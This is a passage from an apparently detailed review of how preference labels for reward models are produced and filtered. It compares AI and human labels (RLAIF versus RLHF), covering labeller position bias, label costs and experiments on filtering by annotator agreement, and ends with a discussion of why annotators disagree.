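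The AI labels were soft labels, taken from the probabilities that the labeller gave to answers A and B. These worked much better than labels rounded to 0 or 1, probably because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated. When the labeller wrote out its reasoning first, it nearly always gave one answer a probability close to 1. For these labels, Bai and colleagues limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which worked better than a limit of 20% to 80%. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, a label of 0.99 pushes the gap between the two answers' scores towards 4.6, while a label of 0.6 pushes it towards 0.41. The limit therefore preserved which answer the labeller preferred but removed most of its confidence. Without the limit, the assistant learned to give more extreme responses.

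Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained entirely on human labels. But Anthropic had told these crowdworkers to prefer a response that explained its objections over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The human labels used for training came from an earlier period, when annotators had no such instruction, and they probably taught the other assistant to be evasive. Some of the advantage may therefore come from better instructions rather than from the use of AI labels. People could have followed those instructions too, though that would have required a new round of labelling. With too much training, the AI-trained assistant became preachy and added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to provocative prompts.

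### How a language model labels a comparison

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) directly compared human and AI labels, which the Anthropic work had not done. The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For each task, the researchers trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on AI labels for the same dataset. The large version of Google's 2023 model PaLM 2 produced the AI labels, and the reward models and the language models being trained were all based on the extra-small version.

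The labelling prompt had up to four parts:

1. An introduction to the task. The short version just asked which response was better, and the detailed version for summaries defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality.
2. Optional worked examples.
3. The text and the two candidate responses, numbered 1 and 2.
4. A closing line such as "Preferred Response=", which the labeller had to complete with a 1 or a 2.

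Lee and colleagues didn't take the completed answer itself. They read off the log-probabilities ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ that the labeller gave to the tokens "1" and "2", and converted them into a soft label:

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_1} + e^{\ell_2}} = \sigma(\ell_1 - \ell_2)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with log-probabilities in place of scores. Suppose the long necklace answer comes first, and the log-probabilities are −0.3 for "1" and −1.5 for "2". The difference is 1.2, so the long answer gets a probability of 0.77.

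That figure depends partly on the order of the responses, so Lee and colleagues labelled every comparison twice, with the order swapped, and averaged the results. If the long answer gets only 0.45 when it comes second, its final soft label is 0.61. On summaries, the large PaLM 2 chose the same position in both orders 18% of the time, and in 94% of those cases it chose the first. The extra-small version did so 56% of the time, nearly always choosing the second. Averaging cancels the bias, but the resulting label may not be informative. If a labeller gives 0.9 to whichever response comes first, the average is 0.5, and the reward model learns nothing about which response is better.

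Lee and colleagues also let the labeller reason before choosing. They first asked it to discuss the two responses, then added its discussion and the usual closing line to the prompt and read off the probabilities as before. On summaries, reasoning and the detailed introduction together raised the share of AI labels that matched human ones from 76.1% to 78.0%. On helpful dialogue, reasoning with the short introduction raised agreement from 67.8% to 69.1%. On harmless dialogue, two worked examples did best, raising agreement from 69.4% to 72.1%, but on summaries eight examples lowered it to 69.8%. Averaging over 16 randomly sampled discussions also made the labels worse.

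These effects would have been hard to predict. Lee and colleagues found the best prompts by testing candidates on 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled comparisons per task, so human labels still shaped the AI labels.

### Skipping the reward model

Lee and colleagues also tested *direct RLAIF*, which has no comparisons and no reward model. During reinforcement learning, the labeller reads each new response and rates it from 1 to 10. The score is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities:

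$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

If the labeller gives a probability of 0.2 to a rating of 6, 0.5 to a 7 and 0.3 to an 8, the score is 7.1. Rescaling the score to run from −1 to 1 gives a reward of about 0.36.

The method avoids a problem with ordinary reward models, which are trained on responses that the language model wrote before reinforcement learning. As training changes the language model, its responses become less like the ones in that dataset, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. A general-purpose labeller doesn't depend on such a dataset. But it has to score every response during training, which takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues used the extra-small PaLM 2. For helpful dialogue, the labeller was the same model they were about to train, so the model improved by learning from its own ratings.

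### Human and AI labels head to head

Human evaluators ranked responses from the trained models and from the baseline, a fine-tuned model with no reinforcement learning on these labels. Lee and colleagues also estimated the results for responses of equal length (the figures in brackets), because the trained models tended to write longer responses, which people often prefer.

| Comparison | Summarisation | Helpful dialogue |
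|---|---|---|
| RLAIF preferred to the baseline | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| RLHF preferred to the baseline | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |
| Direct RLAIF preferred to the baseline | 74% (65%) | 66% |

The differences between RLAIF and RLHF were not statistically significant. On summaries, length accounted for much of both methods' advantage over the baseline, and to the same extent.

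On harmless dialogue, evaluators rated each response separately and judged 88% harmless after RLAIF, 76% after RLHF and 64% for the baseline. RLAIF's advantage was significant here. Poor human labels may be part of the reason. They came from Anthropic's harmlessness data. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues flipped the most suspect labels in HH-RLHF, the model they trained improved on harmful prompts but not on ordinary requests.

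The reward models themselves gave a different picture. Lee and colleagues measured their accuracy on held-out human labels.

| Reward model trained on | Summarisation | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels | 74.2% | 67.8% | 69.7% |
| Human labels | 79.3% | 76.0% | 72.1% |

Reward models were more accurate when trained on human labels than on AI labels for all three tasks. On helpful dialogue the difference was eight points, yet evaluators liked the two resulting language models equally. On harmless dialogue, the more accurate reward model produced the worse language model. One explanation is that the test labels came from the same source as the human training labels. A reward model trained on those labels can learn the habits of that group of annotators, which raises its accuracy without making its scores more useful. A developer who chose between human and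 AI labels by reward-model accuracy would have chosen human labels for all three tasks without getting a better language model.

One weakness of the test is that Lee and colleagues relied partly on a language model's judgement to choose which version of each model to evaluate, for RLHF as well as RLAIF, so the RLHF models weren't entirely free of AI feedback. They also noticed that RLHF summaries sometimes contained invented details, such as an age that the post never gave, while RLAIF summaries were sometimes less fluent, but a blind rating of 70 examples found no significant difference between the two.

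Training one reward model on both human and AI labels didn't improve on human labels alone. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries over the baseline's in 71% of comparisons, against 74% for human labels alone, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Other ways of combining the two might work better.

### Did the labeller match people as well as people match each other?

In Lee and colleagues' study, the AI labeller matched human labels on 78% of summary comparisons. They compared this with an estimate that people agree with each other on 73% to 77% of such comparisons, and concluded that the labeller performed well in absolute terms. But the 78% covers only comparisons where the annotator was highly confident, meaning a rating of 1, 2, 8 or 9 on a nine-point scale. The 73% to 77% estimate, from Stiennon and colleagues, covers the whole dataset, including the close calls.

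The difference could easily be several percentage points. The researchers in Stiennon et al. agreed far more often on easy comparisons than on hard ones. If the AI labeller matched people on 78% of the confident half of a dataset and 65% of the rest, its overall agreement would be 71.5%, slightly below the human range.

The dialogue results are better evidence for the AI labeller, because Lee and colleagues applied no confidence filter there. It matched 69.1% of the human labels for helpfulness and 72.1% of those for harmlessness. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with their own crowdworkers only 63% of the time. The samples differed, and the AI figures come from the best of several prompts, but the results suggest that the labeller predicted a crowdworker's choice at least as well as another person would have.

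Even if the AI labeller beat people on this measure in a fair comparison, that wouldn't mean it had better judgement. A labeller that always picks the more popular response matches annotators more often than they match each other, simply because it never picks the less popular one.

### How good do the labels have to be?

Smaller AI labellers matched human labels less often. On the same confident comparisons, the large PaLM 2 matched 78.0%, the small version 73.8% and the extra-small version 62.7%. Part of the decline probably comes from position bias, which was by far the strongest in the smallest model.

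The language models' performance fell much less than one would expect from these figures. Evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained on the extra-small version's labels to the baseline's 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the model trained on the large version's labels (p = 0.07). The reward model trained on the extra-small version's labels had an accuracy of 66.4%, apparently higher than that of the labels themselves. That can happen when many of the errors are random. When labels are averaged over both orders of the responses, mistakes due to position favour long and short summaries about equally, so they mostly cancel out over tens of thousands of comparisons.

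The extra-small version did better still when its ratings were used directly, without a separate reward model. People preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time, and to those produced using a reward model trained on its labels 60% of the time. Some of the improvement might come from rating one response at a time, which avoids order bias. Lee and colleagues suggest that the reward model loses information when it learns from the labels, and that its scores later become out of date.

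In another experiment, which suggests the opposite, Lee and colleagues trained two models on labels that differed only in the prompt given to the labeller. One set matched human labels 76.1% of the time and the other 78.0%. Evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained on the second set 59% of the time, or 55% after correcting for length. That is a surprisingly large effect for a difference of 1.9 points, and the reward model trained on the second set was less accurate than the other, at 74.2% against 77.9%.

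Lee and colleagues acknowledge that two models are too few to settle the question. The model trained on the better labels beat the baseline 67% of the time in this experiment, compared with 71% in the main experiment, which used the same labelling prompt. If results can differ by four percentage points with the same prompt, the two experiments on label quality may not conflict.

### More labels for the same money

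Lee and colleagues estimated that a human label for a pair of summaries cost $0.67 and an AI label $0.06. The human price was Google Cloud's charge for reading about 300 words and excluded the cost of training annotators. The AI price was for GPT-4 at 2023 rates, writing out its reasoning and judging the pair in both orders. At the mid-2026 price of Qwen-3-32B, an open model, the same work would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

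The case for AI labels is strong even at 2023 prices, by the rule of thumb that N labels with error rate e are worth about N(1 − 2e)² error-free labels. Suppose human annotators are right 85% of the time, which would make two of them agree on about 75% of comparisons. For $670, a developer can buy either 1,000 human labels, worth about 490 error-free ones, or 11,000 AI labels. The AI labels would be worth as much as the human ones if just over 60% of them were right.

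However, the rule assumes that errors are random, and an AI labeller's errors often aren't. If the labeller favours long answers, 11,000 of its labels will teach the reward model that preference more firmly than 1,000 would. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) calls an AI labeller biased whenever its probability of preferring a response differs from the human probability. By that definition, a labeller that always picks the more popular response is still biased if it gives that response a 95% probability when 75% of people would choose it. Correcting such bias takes at least some human labels on the same kind of comparison.

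Human annotators share biases too, including a preference for longer responses. But people with different tastes will disagree about some comparisons, so the developer can at least see that there is something to look into, which isn't possible with a single AI labeller.

### Tests with newer models

PaLM 2 is long out of date, and current models are much better judges. I found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that changes only the source of the labels, as Lee and colleagues did. The recent studies cover narrower questions.

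*Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025) tested reward models built on Llama 3 8B and trained on AI labels. With ordinary training, the models predicted human labels with 71%, 76% and 82% accuracy on three tasks. Training that took the difficulty of the comparisons into account raised these figures to 77%, 81% and 89%. So how a developer uses AI labels can matter as much as where they come from, but the results don't show whether AI or human labels are better, because they include no reward model trained on human labels.

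*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent comparison. The researchers spent equal amounts of money on human and synthetic data. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the synthetic prompts and both responses to each. Qwen-3-32B then judged each pair 32 times, with the responses in random order, and the majority decided the label. Each synthetic comparison cost one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summarisation, nearly all of it for the judging. They put the cost of a human-labelled comparison at $1.30. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the chosen responses, then trained them with direct preference optimisation. Another AI model judged the trained models' responses against reference responses.

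At the same cost, human data never beat synthetic data. For helpfulness, $100 bought 76 human comparisons or about 9,800 synthetic ones. Most of the gain from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars, after which more of it made little difference or made results worse. One model's win rate fell from 88% to 79% when the budget rose to $1,000. Results from human data kept improving, and at $13,000 training on the HelpSteer3 human comparisons beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models.

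That last result looks different when the number of comparisons is equal. The $13,000 bought 10,000 human comparisons, and $100 bought about as many synthetic ones. For those two models, then, the human data was better but cost 130 times as much. On summarisation, the human data was worse even in equal numbers. Llama 3.1 8B reached a win rate of 59% with 10,000 human comparisons and as high as 72% with synthetic ones.

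These results are weak evidence about the labels themselves, because the prompts and responses also differed. The human summarisation data consists of summaries from 2020 or earlier, and fine-tuning on the chosen ones teaches a model to write like them, however good the labels are. The AI judge may also favour the same kinds of responses as the AI labeller. Banerjee and colleagues checked the judge on 50 comparisons per task and found that it agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other, but a substantial bias could go undetected in a sample that small.

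They also found large differences between sources of human data. Models trained on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset ended up worse than before training. Its preference labels come from Reddit scores, which depend on humor and visibility as well as helpfulness. A good result for RLAIF may therefore only reflect a bad human dataset, so developers comparing AI labels with human ones need to consider where the human labels came from.

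### What developers use now

Developers of open models often train on AI labels. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) give Zephyr, Tülu 3 and Olmo 2 as examples in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. In UltraFeedback, one of the best-known datasets of this kind, several models answer each prompt and an AI judge scores four of the answers. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen response, and one of the other three, picked at random, becomes the rejected one.

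The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 have since also dropped the judge. They paired a response from a large model with one from a small model of the same family and assumed that the large model's was better. Melikidze and colleagues tested this with two Qwen 3 models, of 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, and found that it worked well only for direct preference optimisation. In their own method, they pick out pairs in which one response is probably much better than the other, and use an AI judge to label only those. This matched or beat earlier methods with as little as a sixth of the labelled data. They chose an AI judge to make large experiments affordable, and say they don't aim to replace human preferences entirely.

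The leading laboratories publish less about their labels. Lambert describes Constitutional AI as the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data in RLHF and reports that Anthropic uses it for its Claude models. According to OpenTrain AI's *RLAIF vs RLHF*, a vendor's summary of Anthropic's documents, Anthropic combines Constitutional AI with preference choices by crowdworkers and testing by outside experts. The summary doesn't give the share of preference labels that comes from each source.

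## Whether filtering by agreement raises reward-model accuracy

To test an agreement filter directly, researchers need several labels on every comparison. They can then train one reward model on the comparisons that pass the filter and others on the unfiltered labels, and score them all on the same held-out data. *HelpSteer2-Preference* ran a similar test, but it put back only some of the comparisons that its filters had removed. Meta has run the most complete test so far, and found almost no difference in accuracy between training on only the agreed comparisons, on all labels, and on a single label per comparison.

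### Meta's test on chats with AI characters

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The reward models predict which of two responses people will find more engaging. For one experiment, three annotators independently judged each comparison in a sample from user conversations, and the team built three training sets from their labels. Agreed-only training used only the comparisons on which all three annotators chose the same response. All-label training used every label, including conflicting ones, and single-label training used one randomly chosen label per comparison.

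The team trained two designs of reward model on each set. The pointwise design, which is the usual one, scores each response separately. The pairwise design reads both together and predicts which is better. One test set had a single random label per comparison, and the other contained only comparisons on which all three annotators agreed.

| Training data | Pointwise, agreed test | Pointwise, random labels | Pairwise, agreed test | Pairwise, random labels |
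|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three sets | 66.84% | 59.01% | 67.08% | 59.10% |
| Agreed-only | 70.86% | 59.02% | 72.87% | 60.60% |
| All-label | 70.59% | 58.94% | 72.08% | 61.50% |
| Single-label | 70.96% | 60.18% | 72.50% | 60.70% |

On the agreed test, the three kinds of training scored within 0.4 points of each other for the pointwise design and within 0.8 points for the pairwise design. Single-label training scored highest in one design and agreed-only training in the other. Nie and colleagues give no margins of error, but even with 2,000 test comparisons, each score would be uncertain by about two points either way, so the order of the three means very little. The experiment is good evidence against a large benefit from filtering for this task, but it could easily have missed a benefit of about one point.

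Nie and colleagues conclude that a reward model can often learn the common pattern in noisy labels. They warn that engagement is subjective, and that tasks requiring factual precision may still need stricter agreement. This is plausible, because when annotators disagree about a fact, at least one of them is wrong, but they didn't test it. They also didn't follow this distinction themselves. When they trained the characters to decide for themselves when to send a picture, they kept only data on which several reviewers agreed, and gave the task's subjectivity as the reason.

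### Equal accuracy at unequal cost

If the reward models are equally accurate, single-label training is much better value. It needs only one label per comparison, while agreed-only training needs three, even for comparisons it discards. The developer can spend the savings on labeling new comparisons.

Meta's experiment left out that last option, so it probably understates the case for single labels. Other results in *CharacterFlywheel* suggest how much new comparisons can matter. A pointwise reward model trained on data up to September 2024 scored 72.5% on the September batch and 57.2% on October's. The next version, also trained on the October data, scored 72.1% on the October batch. This 15-point gain is far larger than any difference between filtered and unfiltered labels, but it came from matching a new set of conversations and wouldn't carry over to a dataset that never changes.

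The agreed-only result shows that the comparisons that passed the filter were more useful on average, since a smaller number of them produced the same accuracy. For a developer who already has three labels per comparison, perhaps because a vendor collected them for quality control, the filter adds no labeling cost and saves some training time. All-label training also did no better than single-label training on the agreed test, although by the theory of Cheng and colleagues the second and third labels should have helped. Perhaps there was little left to learn from these comparisons, given that training on any of the three sets raised accuracy by only four to six points.

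### Why the test set matters

The random-label columns look quite different. Training barely moved the pointwise scores, and Nie and colleagues take this to mean that single labels are too noisy to separate a trained reward model from an untrained one. We can work out how much of a gain the noise should hide. Suppose that a share p of people prefer the more popular of two responses, and that the reward model picks that response with probability a. Its chance of matching a randomly chosen person is

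$$ap + (1-a)(1-p) = (1-p) + (2p-1)\,a$$

When 70% of annotators prefer the same response, a reward model that always predicts the majority preference matches an individual annotator's label only 70% of the time. Each ten-point increase in how often the model predicts the majority preference raises its accuracy on individual labels by four points. When annotators are evenly divided, the model's expected accuracy is 50% whichever response it predicts.

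Noise should therefore shrink a gain without removing it. The pairwise results fit this, with gains of 5.0 to 5.8 points on the agreed test and 1.5 to 2.4 on random labels. The pointwise model with agreed-only training is harder to explain, because it gained 4.0 points on the agreed test and nothing on random labels. If the agreed comparisons made up 40% of the random-label test set, a gain of 4.0 points on them should have raised the overall score by 1.6. For the overall score to stay the same, the model must have become about 2.7 points worse on the contested comparisons. That drop could be chance, but the filter could also have caused it, and an agreed test set would not show it.

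Which reward model scores higher can depend on the test set. In a hypothetical example, annotators are unanimous on 40% of held-out comparisons and split two to one on the rest. A model trained only on agreed comparisons picks the majority's response on 90% of the unanimous comparisons and 50% of the contested ones, while a model trained on all comparisons does so on 88% and 60%. The first model is more accurate on the unanimous comparisons, but the second is more accurate on the full set, at about 71% compared with 66%.

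| Test labels | Trained on agreed comparisons | Trained on everything |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous comparisons only | 90.0% | 88.0% |
| All comparisons, majority label | 66.0% | 71.2% |
| All comparisons, one random label | 66.0% | 67.2% |

The first row favours the filter because its test excludes the comparisons that the filter removed from training. The last row ranks the models correctly but shows a five-point difference as one point.

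In real results, the ranking of training methods also depends on the test. The 3-billion-parameter model that Fang and colleagues trained on MultiPref's majority labels scored higher than its soft-label counterpart on RewardBench but lower on PPE-P (57.1% versus 59.3%). In Meta's pairwise results, all-label training ranked last of the three methods when tested on agreed comparisons and first when tested on random labels.

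Testing against individual labels can also give a strong reward model an unremarkable score. Zhang and colleagues tested two large public reward models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, against every annotator's label on held-out MultiPref comparisons. The models matched 65.1% and 63.8% of the labels, slightly less than the 66.3% matched by an 8-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref's majority labels. The small model had the advantage of training on labels from the same annotators, but disagreement among annotators also limits how much higher a better model can score.

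Zhang and colleagues recommend testing general ability only on items where people largely agree, and their argument is reasonable. They examined the 50 prompts in WildBench that their reward model predicted would be most divisive. WildBench uses an AI judge to score responses to real users' prompts. On 21 of the 50, some models had complied and others had refused, and the judge always preferred compliance. On six others, a model had asked the user what they meant, and that response lost five times. A developer may have sound reasons for training a model to refuse or to ask, so these items mostly penalise a policy choice.

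Removing test items on which annotators disagree is reasonable for ranking chat models but not for testing agreement filters, because the same rule would then select both the training data and the test data. Jin and colleagues' benchmark has this limitation, since they removed such items. So does the test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which used only "much better" choices.

Filtering test sets by agreement is also an expensive way to reduce noise. If 70% of people prefer the better response in every comparison, a three-annotator unanimity filter requires about eight labels for each comparison it keeps. As with training labels, the budget is better spent on labeling more comparisons. For the same cost, a large test set with single labels can detect a smaller difference between two reward models, even though both models will score lower on it.

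### An earlier test on summaries

Gooding and Mansoor asked in 2023 whether comparisons with high annotator agreement make better training data. They drew four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each from the summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues that more than one person had judged. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one matched the original data's spread of agreement levels, and one was a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested all four models on 1,267 randomly chosen comparisons.

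The reward model trained on comparisons with a range of agreement levels learned fastest and was the most accurate. The model trained on the lowest-agreement comparisons was clearly the worst. This is unsurprising, because when annotators split evenly, as they did 11 to 11 on one comparison, there is no majority preference for the model to learn.

They then checked what each reward model had learned, using news summaries that experts had rated on four qualities. The table gives the Kendall rank correlation between the reward model's scores and the experts' ratings, which is 1 if both put the summaries in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

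| Training set | Coherence | Relevance | Factual consistency | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The spread set did better than the highest-agreement set on coherence and relevance (whether the summary picks out the important content), but the highest-agreement set did far better on factual consistency. The factual consistency result fits Meta's warning about factual tasks, but it fits less well with Gooding and Mansoor's own view that models mostly learn superficial things, such as grammar, from easy, high-agreement comparisons.

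However, the random set had nearly the same mix of agreement as the spread set, which the paper lists as a limitation. On factual consistency, the random set scored 0.69 and the spread set 0.35. Since two sets with similar agreement differed by 0.34, the difference of 0.40 between the spread and highest-agreement sets may be due in large part to which comparisons happened to be in each. Repeating the experiment with several draws of each set would have settled this.

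They also used the reward models to train a small summariser, and scored its summaries with three versions of ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. The spread set again gave the best results before overfitting began, and the lowest-agreement set gave the worst. With the highest-agreement reward model, two of the three scores didn't improve. ROUGE is a poor measure here, though, because in the same comparison with expert ratings, all three versions tracked the experts less closely than the highest-agreement reward model did, on every quality.

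All four sets had 2,000 comparisons, so the experiment compares kinds of data and provides little evidence about the effect of filtering a fixed dataset. Filtering would have left the highest-agreement model with fewer comparisons than the other models, so the equal sizes helped it, but it still wasn't the most accurate.

### Filtering in text classification

Researchers who train text classifiers have studied this problem for longer. Jamison and Gurevych (2015), in *Noise or additional information?*, used five existing datasets in which several crowdworkers had labelled each item. For each task, they trained one classifier on all the items, using the majority or average label, and others only on items above an agreement cutoff. The filtered training sets were subsets of the full set, so unlike the summary experiment, this comparison included the effect of losing data. They tested all the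 classifiers on unfiltered items.

| Task | All items | Looser cutoff | Stricter cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating political bias in sentences | 0.236 | 0.231 | 0.140 |
| Checking word stems | 0.797 | 0.796 | not tested |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 0.513 | 0.543 | 0.499 |
| Tagging parts of speech in tweets | 0.790 | 0.810 | 0.771 |
| Rating sadness in headlines | 0.446 | 0.453 | 0.326 |

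The two rating tasks are scored by correlation, and the others by F1, which combines precision and recall. Jamison and Gurevych report a significant benefit in four of the five tasks, but the overall score rose in only three. For political bias, the benefit appeared only on test items with low agreement. The stricter cutoff did worse than no filter wherever they tried it, because too little data remained. Soft labels brought no consistent gain.

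The looser filter helped most on the low-agreement test items. On political bias, the correlation for those items rose from 0.144 to 0.210. This may be partly because, where several cutoffs were available, the cutoff was chosen for working best on low-agreement items in separate development data. Some of the samples were also tiny, with only 20 low-agreement headlines in the sadness task.

These were small classifiers built on word counts and similar features, which have little capacity to average out bad labels. *RA-DPO* (Wang, Raeissi and colleagues, 2026) found no such benefit in language models trained to classify social media posts as sexist or not. Six annotators had labelled each post in the main dataset. For every post, the majority's answer became the chosen response and the opposite answer the rejected one. The models trained on these pairs by direct preference optimisation, with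 no reward model.

The filter ranked pairs mainly by agreement, and its top 30% were all unanimous. GPT-4o trained on those 1,661 pairs reached an F1 of 0.821, the same as with all 5,536, so it needed only a fraction of the data. Which pairs it was trained on made little difference. With half of the pairs, it scored 0.819 when the filter chose them and 0.814 when they were chosen at random, a difference well within chance. Wang, Raeissi and colleagues compared filtered and random subsets five times, across two datasets and three models. None of the differences was significant, and the random subset scored slightly higher in two of the comparisons.

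Weak evidence suggests that strict filtering can hurt accuracy when the training set is very small. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 554 pairs scored 0.512 when annotators agreed unanimously on every pair and 0.543 when the pairs were chosen at random (p = 0.03). The gap disappeared when the selected pairs had the same mix of agreement levels as the full dataset. A Qwen model of the same size showed no real difference.

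Training GPT-4o only on the 665 pairs from evenly split posts lowered its score to 0.653, from 0.724 with no training. A three-to-three vote has no majority, so the "chosen" answers in these pairs were in effect arbitrary. The same pairs made up 12% of the full dataset and did no visible harm there.

In this experiment, the trained GPT-4o models, except the one trained on even splits, were right 91% to 94% of the time on test posts where at least five of the six annotators agreed. On the other posts, they were right 63% to 67% of the time, compared with 61% for the untrained model. Nearly all the benefit of training came on the high-agreement posts, whichever pairs the model had trained on.

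Evidence from classification tasks only partly applies to chat preferences. Most words in a tweet have a correct part of speech, so disagreement about them usually means that an annotator made a mistake. But two chatbot responses can both be good, so filtering chat preferences by agreement may remove differences in taste.

### The experiment that is missing

No experiment has yet compared the choices at equal cost, on several tasks, with both kinds of test set and a trained language model at the end. For one task, it could start with 10,000 comparisons labelled three times each and another 20,000 labelled once. That supports five training sets:

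- 30,000 comparisons with one label each, taking one label at random from each of the first 10,000
- the unanimous comparisons among the first 10,000
- all 30,000 labels on the first 10,000
- majority labels on the first 10,000
- a random subset of the first 10,000, equal in size to the unanimous set, with majority labels

Each of the first four sets took 30,000 labels to build. The last set is the control from *RA-DPO*, which separates the effect of choosing comparisons that annotators agree on from the effect of having fewer comparisons.

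The test comparisons should come from different prompts and have perhaps ten votes each. The researchers could then report accuracy on random labels, near-unanimous comparisons and divided ones, without treating any one of these as the truth. If two reward models disagree on 15% of the test comparisons, 5,000 comparisons are enough to detect a difference in accuracy of about 1.1 points. Detecting a half-point difference would take about 23,000. Each reward model also needs several training runs, as in *ResponseRank*, because one lucky run can produce a gap of that size.

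The 50,000 training labels and 50,000 test votes would cost $130,000 per task at $1.30 a label, the price Banerjee and colleagues assumed for a human comparison. The tasks should include at least one where facts settle most disputes, such as answering medical questions, and one where most disputes are about taste, such as creative writing. If Meta's warning about factual tasks is right, the filter will help more with the factual task.

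The last step is to train a language model with each reward model and have people compare the results. The KL penalty needs separate tuning for each one, since agreed-only training tends to widen the gaps between scores, which makes a fixed penalty weaker relative to the reward. Reward-model scores can't replace the human comparison. One of Meta's reward models scored the twelfth version of the company's character model higher than the previous version on 70.7% of user prompts, but when real users tried it for a week, the depth of their engagement fell by 2.9%.

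## Whether disagreement is error, taste or the absence of a preference

Suppose nine in ten people prefer the longer of two answers about a necklace, one in ten prefers the shorter, and every comparison in a dataset splits this way. If three annotators judge each comparison and a filter keeps only the unanimous ones, only about one in 700 of those kept will favor the short answer. The figure is the same if everyone prefers the long answer but annotators click the wrong button 10% of the time. The filter then removes nearly all the mistakes, whereas in the first case it removes nearly all evidence of what a tenth of people prefer.

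Votes alone can't separate error from taste. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of social media posts labelled as hateful or offensive, notes that with three labels per post, a two-to-one split could mean that the dissenter misread the post or has a different threshold for offence. Annotators may also have had no preference and picked something because the form required an answer, in which case dropping their labels removes nobody's views.

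### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues listed causes of disagreement after reading 100 random comparisons that annotators disagreed on from each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Three of them then coded 50 new examples from each dataset, choosing as many causes as applied, and agreed with each other moderately well (kappa was just under 0.6).

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
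|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length (verbosity) | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Error in a response | 14% | 24% |

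Each column adds up to about 160% because disagreement over one comparison can have several causes. The samples were small, so the larger figures could be off by eight percentage points or more.

The necklace pair is their example of a disagreement about length. Their example of an underspecified prompt is "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a kind of database). One response describes the server in the first person, and the other shows a command line and waits for input. Each response fits a reasonable reading of the request.

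"Error" here means a mistake in a response, such as an invented fact, that some annotators missed or thought unimportant. The list has no entry for annotators who misread the task or clicked the wrong button, so it can't show how much disagreement comes from carelessness. Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influence over 75% of disagreements. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) infers from this that pure annotation error accounts for less than 25%.

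That reading goes too far. Two chatbot responses nearly always differ in length or format, so a reader can find such a difference even when the disagreement came from an annotator's mistake. A useful check would be to apply the same classification to comparisons that annotators agreed on. If 38% of those also had conspicuous differences in length, length would explain little of the disagreement.

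Some disagreement comes from weak preferences. In *PADMÉ* (2026), three annotators compared 150 pairs and marked each choice as a guess, a leaning or certain. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.545 on the 41 pairs where all three were certain and 0.270 on the rest. If annotators chose each side equally often, any two would have agreed on about 77% of the first group and 64% of the second. Even annotators who were certain disagreed fairly often.

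Annotators may also like both responses. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) let people accept as many responses as they wanted, and across 321 judgements they most often accepted more than one. If two such people have to pick a single winner, they may pick different ones, and the dataset then records a disagreement even though each would have accepted both responses.

### What an agreement filter would thin out

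Annotators disagreed on 39% of MultiPref comparisons, and 14% of those disagreements involved an error in a response. Disagreements involving an error therefore make up about 5% of the whole dataset, compared with about 15% for disagreements over length. In HelpSteer2, the figures are about 6% and 11%. A filter that dropped the disagreements from MultiPref would mostly remove comparisons that don't involve an error.

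Dropping comparisons is a mistake even when the disagreement comes from annotator error. If one annotator missed a mistake in a response, the reward model needs the other annotators' labels to learn to penalise it. An agreement filter removes comparisons where the mistake is subtle and leaves those where it is obvious. Using the majority label would be better if most annotators noticed the mistake, but they may not have. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), users sometimes picked answers with more errors, although truthfulness was the value they requested most.

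The filter would also thin out requests with several reasonable readings, creative writing, and explanations pitched at different levels of expertise. (Zhang and colleagues' percentages are shares of the contested comparisons, so they don't show what fraction of all creative-writing prompts, say, would go.)

Filtering would also remove disagreements over refusals. One MultiPref user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response lists some, and the other says that physical discipline isn't acceptable. But annotators disagreed far more often about how to refuse than about whether to refuse. For example, when a user asks why Latinos are privileged, one response says that everyone can experience both privilege and oppression, while the other apologises and rejects the premise. After filtering, the reward model would have little evidence about which tone people prefer in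 a refusal.

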